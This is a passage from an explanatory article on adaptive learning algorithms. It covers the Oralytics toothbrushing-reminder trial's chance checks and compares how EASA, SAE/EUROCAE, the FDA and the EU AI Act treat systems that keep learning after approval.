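During the trial, the learner's estimates increasingly favoured prompts in some situations. To check whether chance could explain this, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in the situation under study.

The evidence that evening prompts helped was stronger than chance would explain for participants who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. There was similar evidence that morning prompts didn't help engaged participants who already brushed well. But the morning estimates showed an equally convincing upward trend for poor brushers who had received more prompts and hadn't opened the app, and that trend was probably due to chance. A team that looked only at the learner's own estimates would have counted that trend as a success.

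These results describe what the algorithm learned, not whether participants' teeth benefited. The deployment paper leaves the main analysis of how the prompts affected brushing to separate work. Everyone in the trial used the same learning algorithm, so there was no group with a frozen policy to test whether the weekly updates helped. A follow-up randomised trial, listed in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, is due to enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027.

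Oralytics is also an easy case for safety, because both actions were acceptable at any time. Choosing at random is a sensible fallback for a toothbrushing reminder, but not for an engine or a drug dose. Trella and colleagues note that when an action can have harmful side effects, the choice of actions has to be restricted based on the participant's current condition.

### Where the rules draw the line

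Regulators mostly care about whether a system changes after approval. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Sense of "online" and "offline" | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance and 2025 proposal | Operation: an offline model no longer changes in service | Outside the present scope |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | Operation | Outside the scope of the drafts, which deal with supervised learning |
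| FDA change control plans | Doesn't depend on either word; the issue is changes after authorisation | Not excluded |
| EU AI Act | Doesn't depend on either word; refers to systems that "continue to learn" | Covered if the system meets the Act's general definition of AI |

#### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its machine-learning guidance in 2024. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning in models that are frozen at approval. The agency's November 2025 rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, is limited to the same two kinds of learning. Neither document is binding law, and the proposal can change before adoption.

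The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its drafts cover only supervised learning and exclude systems that keep learning in operation. A manufacturer would need to check the current issue before relying on those limits.

These texts restrict both when a system learns and how it learns. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is "offline" in the aviation sense, even if it learned by trial and error in a simulator, but it is still out of scope because it used reinforcement learning. A network trained by supervised learning to copy an existing controller could be in scope, although copying doesn't make the resulting controller safe.

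#### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to instead get advance approval for a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

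The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, so it doesn't rule out learning after release. But the manufacturer has to specify the changes and the tests each must pass. This suits scheduled retraining well. A learner that updates after every patient would need automatic tests that keep up with its updates, and the manufacturer would have to show that those tests catch dangerous changes.

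#### The EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback, where biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 43 treats planned changes much as the FDA does. A change that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment and included in the technical documentation doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

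The Act has separate rules for testing in real-world conditions, because this takes place before release. Article 60 lets providers test certain high-risk systems outside a laboratory under certain conditions. These include an approved plan, informed consent in most cases and a time limit of six months, extendable once by another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A learner that recommends settings to a human operator could meet this condition, but this would be difficult for one that directly controls a machine and could destroy it with a single bad action.

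Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to aircraft. EU lawmakers left it to aviation rules to take those requirements into account, which EASA's proposal is partly meant to do.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity supply. The later one applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
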